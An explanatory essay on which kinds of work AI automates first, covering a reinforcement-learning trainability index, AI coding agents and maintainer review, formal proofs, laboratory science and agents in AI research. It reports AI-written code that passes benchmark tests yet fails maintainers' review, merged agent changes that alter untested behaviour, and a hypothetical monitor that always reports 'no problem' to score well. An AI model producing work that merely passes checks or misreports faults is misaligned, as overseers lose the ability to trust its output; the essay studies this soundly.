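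Developers have a financial reason to favour tasks that many people do in much the same way, because building a training environment is a fixed cost that they have to recover from the savings on each task. Suppose an environment for matching invoices costs $500,000 and the resulting system saves $2 per invoice. The savings cover the cost after 250,000 invoices, which would take 50 years with one customer that handles 5,000 invoices a year, but less than three weeks with a thousand such customers. A checkable task that only a few firms need may therefore stay with people, while developers put much more effort into grading a common task that is harder to check.

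Farboodi, Koh and Xia model a related process in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026). As Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink summarise it, doing a task produces data, the data improve the algorithm, and the better algorithm increases the task's output, which produces more data. The loop runs faster for tasks whose results are easy to verify and that give frequent signals of success.

An example shows how this could lead to one task being automated before another. Suppose a system starts with 10,000 corrected invoices, makes errors on 10% of new ones, and halves its error rate each time its number of examples quadruples. Customers send it 10,000 invoices a month and correct its mistakes. After three months it has 40,000 examples and an error rate of 5%. If the improvement attracts enough customers to raise the volume to 40,000 invoices a month, it reaches 160,000 examples and an error rate of 2.5%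 after three more months. By contrast, a hundred firms that used AI to choose a product would produce only a hundred results, and those would take two years to arrive.

In this model, what people use AI for today affects what it can do next. AI could become much better at one of two equally checkable tasks because customers adopted it for that task earlier. But this feedback loop stops if customers refuse to let the developer train on their records.

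### Whether firms hand the work over

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, dispute the inference that AI will be used for a task because it can do it. They accept that AI may transform the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but they think the pace depends mostly on how quickly people and organisations can change. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no milestone in a company's laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

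They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around small motors at each machine. Similarly, the imaginary firm could buy a system that matches invoices perfectly and save little, because its suppliers still send paper and its bank still requires the owner's signature.

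Liability can also slow automation. If a system pays $40,000 to the wrong supplier, the firm has to recover the money or bear the loss, so the owner may want a person to approve every payment even if the system makes fewer mistakes than the clerk. Regulators can slow it too. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November, although the company's figures showed that its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

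In the freelance study, clients changed what they bought within eight months, which is good evidence against the general claim that adoption is slow. They didn't need to reorganise anything, and a dull product description carries little risk. A company that starts out with AI also has no old procedures to rebuild. Liability and the need to reorganise therefore slow the automation of some tasks much more than others.

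This matters because the argument is about order. If every task took ten years to hand over, checkable tasks would still go first, but adoption can change the order if firms hand over low-risk writing within months and take decades to hand over medical decisions. Narayanan also allows an exception to the whole framework if there is a break with the past, such as AI that rapidly improves itself.

### From expert guesses to exposure indices

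Researchers have tried for years to turn such arguments into a ranking of occupations. Four years after Frey and Osborne's estimate for whole occupations, Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell listed the properties that make a task suitable for machine learning. Their list included clear feedback, a definable goal and plenty of digital data, which are close to the conditions in this argument. It also included the absence of long chains of reasoning, which is outdated now that models reason at length about mathematics and code. In 2018, Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Daniel Rock scored O*NET tasks in this way and found that most occupations had some suitable tasks but few had only suitable ones.

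Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. They separated tasks that a model could speed up on its own from those that would also need additional software. They found that about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed. Their index doesn't separate automation from augmentation, so it includes tasks that a person would still do in less time, such as a lawyer's work on a contract.

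### The RL Feasibility Index

The RL (reinforcement learning) Feasibility Index, a ranking by Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, is the fullest application of the argument so far. The 44% of tasks that need a body fail the index's "physical gate" and get zero. A language model gives each remaining task eight scores, writing a short justification before each one. A score of 10 is ideal for reinforcement learning.

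The table applies the scale by hand to two of the imaginary firm's tasks. The scores are illustrative.

| Dimension | What earns a high score | Matching invoices | Choosing a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 8 | 2 |
| Simulation | A computer can cheaply copy the setting | 9 | 2 |
| Observability | All the relevant information is in digital form | 7 | 3 |
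| Variability | Every case is much the same | 7 | 2 |
| Decision depth | Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 8 | 3 |
| Feedback | Signals are immediate and specific | 8 | 2 |
| Tool access | Software can do the task without a screen and mouse | 7 | 7 |
| Output | The task leaves something that people can grade | 9 | 6 |
| Average | | 7.875 | 3.375 |

The formula converts the average to a scale from 0 to 100:

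index = (average − 1) / 9 × 100

Matching invoices scores (7.875 − 1) / 9 × 100, or about 76. Choosing a product scores about 26, and the average for all tasks that pass the gate is 52. An occupation's index is the average of its tasks' scores, with more weight on tasks that O*NET rates as important.

The occupation matters because the same words can describe different work. "Prepare reports" scores high for a statistical assistant, who mostly formats tables of numbers, but low for a chief sustainability officer, who has to weigh qualitative evidence and many people's views.

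Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give the eight dimensions equal weight, reasoning that a task that is easy to verify but impossible to simulate is no easier to train AI on than one that is easy to simulate but impossible to verify. An average can hide a task's lowest score. An index based on that score would give 67 for matching invoices and 11 for choosing a product, a wider gap than the published formula produces. The dimensions mostly rise and fall together, and a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation, so the index can't be used to tell whether verification matters more than, say, feedback or simulation.

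### What the ranking looks like

Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks score highest, followed by order clerks at 74, then statistical assistants, travel agents and tax preparers at 71 or 72. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons and floor sanders. A zero means only that developers can't train AI to do the work in software alone. Driving a taxi would presumably fail the physical gate too, yet Waymo has automated it in several cities.

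Mid-level workers are the most exposed, with an average index score of 43, compared with 37 for entry-level workers and 34 for executives. Exposure also peaks in the eighth of ten pay bands, but pay has no clear link to the index once seniority is taken into account.

At first sight, the ranking closely matches the one by Eloundou and colleagues. The next table shows correlations between the two across occupations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

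| How Eloundou and colleagues' measure counts tasks | All tasks | Only tasks that pass the physical gate |
|---|---|---|
| Only those a language model can speed up alone | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| Half credit for those that need extra software | 0.912 | 0.379 |
| Full credit for those that need extra software | 0.888 | 0.005 |
| Half credit, with people doing the rating | 0.854 | −0.102 |

Much of the agreement comes from physical work, since both rankings put dishwashers near the bottom. Among tasks that people can do on a computer, the agreement is much weaker and depends on how the older measure counts extra software. An index of how much time AI saves workers is a poor guide to how easily AI can be trained to do a task, and vice versa.

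The new reinforcement learning index and the older index of exposure to language models differ most clearly on monitoring and control work. Air traffic controllers and nuclear reactor operators, like railway conductors, score high on the new index but low on the older one. Editors, writers and physicists have high exposure to language models but low scores for reinforcement learning when only their non-physical tasks are counted. When all tasks are counted, the occupations on which the indices disagree account for 8.2 million of the 93.7 million US positions in the data.

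Some occupations look trainable mainly because the physical gate, which counts physical tasks as zero, lowers the scores of other occupations. Mental health counsellors and family therapists, for example, score five to seven points above the median occupation, even though the scoring guide uses the results of psychotherapy as an example of something experts dispute. The median is only 29 because so many occupations include physical tasks. When the index leaves those tasks out, the median rises to 56.

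Another concern is the use of language models as judges. When other researchers had three models apply Eloundou and colleagues' method to the same tasks, the models agreed on only 57% to 73% of the labels. Rankings on the new index are much more stable, with correlations of about 0.97 between three models, but the scores themselves vary more. One model gave tasks that passed the gate an average score of 60, while the other two gave them 52. The order of occupations is therefore more trustworthy than any single score.

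### What the index leaves out

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink don't offer the index as a forecast of job losses. Even if AI takes over half of an occupation's tasks, employment could rise if the work becomes cheaper and customers buy much more of it. People may also take on new tasks. The index doesn't give dates either, because the timing depends on wages, investment and the law. Several high-scoring occupations are fairly low-paid, which weakens the financial case for automating them.

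Nobody has yet tested the index against actual automation. Early evidence from the freelance study doesn't fit the index well, because demand fell for writing, which scores fairly low among computer-based work. The study's comparison group also included office data management, which resembles the clerical work at the top of the index. But these results are from 2023, before training on automatically graded tasks had become central, so the index might fit later data better.

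Air traffic control would be a good test of how much trainability matters. The occupation scores well because a developer could simulate the airspace cheaply and count every near miss. But an aviation authority would have to approve the system and someone would have to answer for a collision, whereas a client can use AI to write a product description without anyone's permission.

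## Software development

Most software doesn't need official approval, and programmers do nearly all their work on a computer. Both make software development easier to automate than air traffic control, and programmers have adopted AI quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of developers said they used AI daily. But writing code is only one part of making software, and AI has changed some of the other parts much less.

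### Why software went early

Programmers had built much of what AI training needs before anyone wanted it for that purpose. They keep a project's files in a repository, which records every saved change (a "commit") and lets them undo it, so an AI agent can fail and start again. They also write automatic tests to catch errors in their code, and those tests can grade an AI's attempts.

Much software development is public. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) is a census of 180 million repositories. On GitHub, a site where programmers share projects, someone reports a bug and a developer proposes a repair in a "pull request", which the project's maintainers discuss and may merge into the main version. The record therefore links a problem to a solution and often to a test, a form in which few other professions publish their work. Epoch AI describes SWE-bench Verified, for years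 the standard test of AI bug fixing, as consisting of 500 such repairs from twelve popular Python projects.

The people who build coding tools can also judge them without hiring outside experts. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, engineers at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, test each new model on a real day of work and ask whether they would keep the code. AI laboratories have a further reason to care about these tools, since they write a lot of software themselves.

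These advantages mattered at different times. GitHub launched Copilot, which suggests code as a developer types, in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) attributes software's early start to the structure of code and the large supply of training data. Automatic tests probably became more important later, when developers began training agents to carry out whole repairs. AI's lead in software therefore seems to have begun with publicly available code rather than automatic tests. Similarly, ChatGPT replaced some freelance writing before anyone could grade writing automatically.

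### Five kinds of software work

The next table gives rough ratings for five kinds of work in late 2026.

| Work | Can AI do it? | Time to check the result | Can people state the goal fully? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a function to given tests | Nearly always | Seconds | Almost |
| Fixing a reported bug | Usually | Minutes, but longer for side effects | Partly |
| Reviewing code | Often | Weeks or months, when missed faults appear | Partly |
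| Designing a system | For familiar kinds of system | Months or years | Poorly |
| Deciding what to build | It can make suggestions | Years | Hardly |

Suppose the imaginary firm wants a function that calculates when to send a reminder 24 hours before an appointment. For a 10 a.m. appointment on the Sunday when the clocks go forward, 24 hours earlier is 9 a.m. on Saturday, though the clinic probably expects 10 a.m. If the tests define the right answer in cases like this, they specify nearly the whole goal. Models are now reliable on small programming tasks. In September, Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular toolkit for building websites, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. The 63 runs cost $75 in total.

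Bug reports leave more details unspecified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the report, the accepted code and the tests often don't match, because maintainers and contributors worked out the details in long discussions. The tests can also be too strict. If the original fix displayed "Invalid date", a test might reject an equally good fix that displays "Date not valid".

Running an agent on such work costs very little. The makers of the programming language Kotlin maintain a benchmark of realistic tasks. In November, the best setup resolved 75% of them, at an average of 84 cents and nine minutes per task. A developer earning $60 an hour who spent ten minutes reading each result would add $10 per task, so most of the expense is now in review.

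Reviewing code is harder to measure than fixing bugs, because a reviewer who approves a faulty change finds out only if the fault shows up later. Design decisions take even longer to judge. For example, a firm that stores records for clinics could keep them all in one database or give each clinic its own. Both designs would pass the same tests, but the firm might learn which was better only when it had a thousand clinics, or when one left and asked for its records back.

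### Code that passes tests and code that maintainers accept

METR has twice compared the results of automatic tests with human judgment. In METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none could be merged without changes.

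Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix such an attempt, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a whole task. The agent therefore saved some work, but someone still had to finish it. The sample was tiny, the reviewers did not maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually strict standards.

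METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) provides much stronger evidence. Four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or a model had written them. The changes addressed 95 reported issues and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests.

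Maintainers disagree with one another, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR scored models relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed clear errors as well as matters of taste.

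The models had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The comparison is a good measure of how much work a first draft still needs, but it gives little indication of what an agent could deliver after a round of feedback.

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. METR found that acceptance rose about ten percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when it counted only the best models of their time. *Are LLMs not getting better?* questions whether the acceptance rates show any progress. It also notes that the 50% time horizon falls from 50 minutes to eight if success means a maintainer's approval.

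Later models have made clear progress by a similar standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition that grades whether a maintainer would merge the code. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks and the criteria for each. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero. On the 50 hardest tasks, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports 29.3% for its successor, Fable 5. Cognition sells a coding agent, but low scores for every model do not obviously help it sell one.

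One of the tasks shows what tests can miss. It required a new function to print every warning in a program. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 called the new function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output was the same, so no test of the output could detect the problem. But if a developer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. The maintainer had made printing the whole warning through the new function an essential criterion, so the solution failed.

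FrontierCode turns part of a maintainer's judgment into criteria a computer can apply. One simple check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken program, where they should fail. Readability and style are graded with rubrics. Developers could use similar criteria as training scores, which would make some of the work on the uncheckable side of METR's gap checkable. But creating each task took its maintainer more than 40 hours, which comes to at least 6,000 hours for the set.

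### A company that doubled its code changes

Benchmarks can't show what happens to a firm when AI writes most of its code. He et al. used records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
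|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Typical size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share labelled as AI-written | Near zero | About 90% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share with an automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

Developers can easily inflate a count of pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but they apparently didn't, since the typical pull request got bigger and new features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

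It is harder to say how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own use of the tools. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. AI may have caused that too, for instance through automated reviewers, but the data aren't enough to tell. Most firms would probably see smaller gains, because this company set no limit on spending for AI tools and had many new projects.

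Reviewers became the bottleneck. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company coped mainly by handing review to automated tools. The typical reviewer wrote no more comments than before but approved about twice as many changes without comment.

Two measures showed no collapse in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures only detect faults that someone notices soon, and a badly chosen database might take years to cause problems.

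### From code to releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang traced the effect through to software that people can install. (Demirer also co-wrote the study of chained tasks.) They linked more than 100,000 GitHub developers to records of their AI use and compared each with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows output after developers had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

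| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, therefore rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people to review and release it. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights is:

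output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the amount of code arriving at that stage and H is the human effort there, and both equal 1 before AI. The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code, it would reach only 1.26. If effective human effort then doubled, perhaps because AI helped reviewers work twice as fast, output would also double, to 2.52. In this model, a firm that already has plenty of code gains a great deal more from better review than from better code-writing, which adds almost nothing.

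Human bottlenecks are a plausible explanation, but other things could produce the same pattern. Many projects release on a fixed schedule and can put more changes into each version. AI may also write longer code for the same result, so a seventeenfold rise in lines is a poor measure of how much more useful work was done.

Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store and slightly in Google Play, with little change on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen on any of the four platforms, and a growing share fail to reach even a modest audience. Either many of the new applications are poor or people haven't found them yet. Both explanations suggest that something other than writing code now keeps these developers from reaching an audience. These figures exclude software that companies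 make for business customers or for their own use.

### What is left for people

Automation in the strict sense has begun. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote most of the code, and nearly a third of pull requests received no human review. The developer who asked for a change may still have read it, so the share that nobody read is probably lower. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests in open source were closed without an explicit review.

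A firm may drop a human check because an automatic one is just as good or because its reviewers have run out of time, and the second seems to happen at least sometimes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had made to speed up programs. Of 30 that maintainers had merged, nine brought no significant improvement or made the program slower, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. Speed is easy to measure, but only one fix in nine came with a speed test.

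Fitting new code into an old system has also remained difficult. In data from He and colleagues, adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The older code also used older technology, so age may not be the whole reason. The result fits METR's early-2025 trial, in which experienced developers on mature open-source projects were 19% slower with AI. Old systems often contain undocumented rules, such as a billing rule that the imaginary firm added for one clinic in 2017. Demirer told MIT Sloan that AI can ease later stages of work as long as they don't depend on this kind of technical or institutional knowledge.

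Someone also has to decide what the software should do. When a feature took three months to build, developers usually asked questions about a vague request long before they had finished. An agent can build the wrong feature in an afternoon, so developers spend more of their time specifying the feature and testing the result.

### Whether the remainder is shrinking

Automation is advancing on each of these remaining tasks. At one company, automated review spread from a fifth of pull requests to more than four fifths without a visible rise in reversals. Scores for mergeable code more than doubled from one leading Claude model to the next. The slowdown in METR's trial involved tools from early 2025, and agents can now work for much longer. Cognition's engineers say they could once leave an agent alone for a few minutes, or perhaps an hour, before it lost track, but they now let agents run overnight.

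Companies also report using AI on large projects. According to The Decoder, the payments company Stripe said that Fable 5 had done five months of engineering work in days, and the report mentions a Ruby codebase of 50 million lines. If that result is typical, old code may not stay difficult for long. But this is one customer's account of a new product, and it doesn't say how many projects went less well. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* goes further, describing a model that works on ambiguous problems for days and questions its own work.

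Independent tests of large projects are moving the same way. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a set of 34 tasks from September 2026, and an agent can spend up to 20 hours on each. One task is to rebuild git, the program that most developers use to track changes, in the programming language Zig. Like the web browser and C compiler that agents had built by early 2026, this is a huge engineering project that requires many design decisions.

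People had already decided what a browser, a compiler and git should do before agents set out to rebuild them. An agent rebuilding git can run any command in both versions and compare the results, so most of the goal is already specified and can be checked. These projects are good evidence that size no longer prevents software work from being automated, but weaker evidence about new products, which have no original to compare against.

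Faster coding could make even that choice easier to test. If a prototype takes a day instead of three months, the hypothetical firm can build four and see which one clinics use. It would learn within weeks what clinics like to try, but it would need longer to learn what they will keep paying for.

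## Research: mathematics, laboratory science and AI development

Researchers face a similar delay when they choose what to study. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof in seconds to hours, but a biologist may need months to find out what a newly discovered enzyme does. AI developers can measure within hours whether a change makes a model train faster, but they may not know for years whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

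### How a computer checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and their sum as 2(m + n). Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n) follows from rules it already contains. If a single step doesn't follow, the kernel rejects the proof.

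A proof assistant's kernel always gives the same result for the same proof and needs no expert, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Verifier's law therefore implies that formal proof should be among the first tasks AI automates.

But the kernel only checks that a proof establishes the statement as written. When Lean works with whole numbers that can't be negative, it sets 3 − 5 equal to 0. The statement "a − b + b = a" is then false, because 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5 rather than 3. Someone who forgets this convention could ask for a proof of the wrong theorem. To catch that mistake, a person still has to read the statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

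### The mathematical results of 2026

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls that summer the tipping point, but points out that Olympiad problems have known answers, so the results did not show that AI could do research.

By the end of 2026, AI could clearly solve open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the most solved in one year was four. The ranking measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is only loosely related to how hard it is.

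Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. AI's share is lower than one might expect, since a single counterexample can settle a question and is often easy to check.

Finding a proof can now cost very little. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account of how an internal version of Astra produced new results on ten open problems. The tokens (word fragments) needed to find the solutions would have cost customers about $2,000 in total. People then worked with the model to write up the arguments as manuscripts, and the model later formalised the arguments, rewriting them so that a computer could check them. By this account, the formal proofs came after the discoveries, though automatic checking may have helped to train the model.

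Checking a proof that isn't formal takes a lot of expert time. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade AI answers to ten research problems for the First Proof project. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that four AI systems between them earned a passing grade on seven of the ten. Experts can't meet like this to check every AI-written proof, especially if each one costs only a few hundred dollars to produce.

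AI can now do much of the formalising too. The largest project so far covers the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages, and few people have read all of it. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version that dozens of AI agents wrote in 24 days under its staff's direction. The work exposed mostly minor errors in the published arguments. A month earlier, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents working under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days.

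Both projects started from proofs that people had already found. Their agents, like those that rebuilt git, had a goal that others had fully specified and a check they could run as often as they liked.

### What mathematicians still decide

Many of AI's early successes in research mathematics came from the hundreds of unsolved problems that Paul Erdős left. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the problems on a website. Erdős sometimes stated a problem ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A proof checker can't choose between the versions, because each one is a precise statement, even those that are trivial.

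A count of newly solved problems can include old solutions. In Bloom's records, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of them had been solved years earlier and nobody had noticed.

The value of a result is even harder to measure. In an August note, METR (2026) concluded that mathematical discovery had probably accelerated, since the number of new papers had doubled in some areas in under a year, but that the value of AI's contributions was difficult to quantify. The number of discoveries can also grow faster than their importance. In the same note, METR reported that discoveries of software security flaws had jumped, but that the increase was generally smaller for more severe flaws and much smaller for flaws that attackers had exploited.

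Once someone has chosen what to prove, Lean can check a proof quickly, but it can't check whether the result is worth proving. It will accept a proof that 8,633 × 7 = 60,431, which no journal would publish. AI can also suggest conjectures and definitions, and some may be good. But mathematicians judge a definition largely by whether it helps them prove other things, and that can take decades to become clear.

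### Laboratory science

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR to defend themselves against viruses, and biologists have adapted it to edit genes. When CNN published *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* in early October, nobody yet knew what the new system did.

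A biologist can't learn from a database whether certain enzymes protect bacteria from viruses. The biologist might order the DNA that encodes the enzymes, insert it into bacteria, grow them, and expose them to viruses to see whether more survive than without it. Each round takes days or weeks. If the bacteria die anyway, the enzymes may be useless, or the biologist may have picked the wrong virus.

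CRISPR itself took much longer. Japanese researchers noticed its odd repeating DNA in 1987, but experiments did not confirm that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007. Biologists showed in 2012 that they could direct one of its enzymes to cut DNA where they chose, and a regulator first approved a treatment based on it in late 2023. Better computers would have shortened only some of that time, because a clinical trial has to follow patients long enough to see whether they stay well.

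People also dispute how much of the discovery was Claude's. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them. If Mestre is right about the guidance, people did some of the choosing here too.

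When experiments are the bottleneck, better ideas help a laboratory much more than additional ones. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a month and one idea in 50 works. It will have one success every five months on average, and a thousand extra ideas of the same quality won't change that. If an AI system can pick out ideas of which one in ten works, the laboratory will average one success a month. But the system needs the results of past experiments to learn to pick well, and those also arrive slowly. Robots can run more experiments at the same time, but experiments that depend on cell growth will still take as long.

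### Epoch AI's task list for AI research

AI development should be easier to speed up than biology, because nearly all of its experiments are computer programs. The simplest check is the training loss, a model's average penalty for its predictions during pretraining. A developer who changes the training program can see within hours whether a small model's loss falls faster. Speed is just as easy to measure. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, and a full-scale test can occupy a large share of a company's chips for months.

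AI research also includes much besides experiments. The O*NET database describes this work too broadly to track its automation. The closest occupation it lists, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks. The first is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a separate list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. The table uses Epoch AI's categories, but the examples and times are illustrative.

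| Category | Example | Time until someone can judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choose which projects get computing power | Months or years |
| Design | Propose a new training method | Days on a small model, months on a large one |
| Build | Write the code for an experiment | Minutes to days |
| Run | Watch a training run for faults | Minutes to days |
| Analyse | Work out why one model did better than another | Days to months |
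| Communicate | Explain a result to colleagues | Hours |

Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to take over one part well before the other. It made especially fine distinctions among tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will do them.

Each task also has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task, but a person directs most of the work and reviews everything. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves the result. Only a 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement, is automation in the strict sense.

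The list is meant to stop forecasters from extrapolating only what is easy to measure. If a benchmark score rises, they can use the list to check which parts of a researcher's work the benchmark covers and which it misses. Epoch AI also hopes people will track the share of tasks that AI has automated. That share could mislead on its own, since AI could do 55 of the 60 tasks while people still spent months on the other five.

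Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are its own staff's judgments and that the list of tasks is based on how people work now. AI systems might not need to do some of these tasks, such as writing a memo to summarize a result, and might make progress in ways completely unlike human research.

### How often OpenAI's agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorts its researchers' use of coding agents into Epoch AI's categories. Use had grown in every category since January. Writing code for research and infrastructure was the main use at the start of the year, and technical help and the monitoring of training runs had since grown notably. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the agents' text output. This measure understates planning because a plan takes fewer words than a program, but OpenAI also reports that people still set its research priorities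 and judge which results to pursue.

By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and a tenth were using more than $7,000. For every eight-hour day of human work, agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 days. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the highest daily bills at $23,000. These figures don't measure how much the agents achieve.

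Agents also seem to have replaced some help from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and the questions apparently didn't move to another channel run by people.

A second report under the same title, which OpenAI published on 18 November, estimates how often agents finish delegated work without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

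| Time the task would take a person | Finished without help, March | Finished without help, October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also vary by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model and sends its answers to users.

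Some of the change since March could come from what researchers ask agents to do. If agents finish 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and researchers delegate equal numbers of each, the overall completion rate is 40%. If better agents finish 70% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, researchers might trust them with more hard tasks. If only a quarter of the tasks were then easy, the overall rate would still be 40%, although the agents had improved at both kinds. Researchers could also learn what agents are good at and delegate more of it, which would raise the rate without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, so the shift to harder tasks is probably the stronger effect, and the figures may understate how much the agents have improved.

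For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify past sessions and estimate how long each task would have taken a person. It excluded sessions with an uncertain outcome. If it did the same in November, the success rates leave out the work that was hardest to judge.

### Whether measurability explains the spread

Agents finished only a quarter of inference-code tasks alone, even though the results are easy to measure. An engineer can send the same requests to the old and new versions, compare the answers and time them, all within minutes. Such tasks are close to ideal for reinforcement learning, so the low success rate suggests that measurability is not the main influence on these rates.

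Monitoring is harder to grade, because a missed fault may not show up until later, but agents did three times as well at it. One reason could be that most training runs are healthy most of the time. If nothing is wrong in 75 checks out of 100, an agent that always reports "no problem" will be right 75% of the time and miss every fault. Splitting the 79% into faults caught and false alarms would make it more informative.

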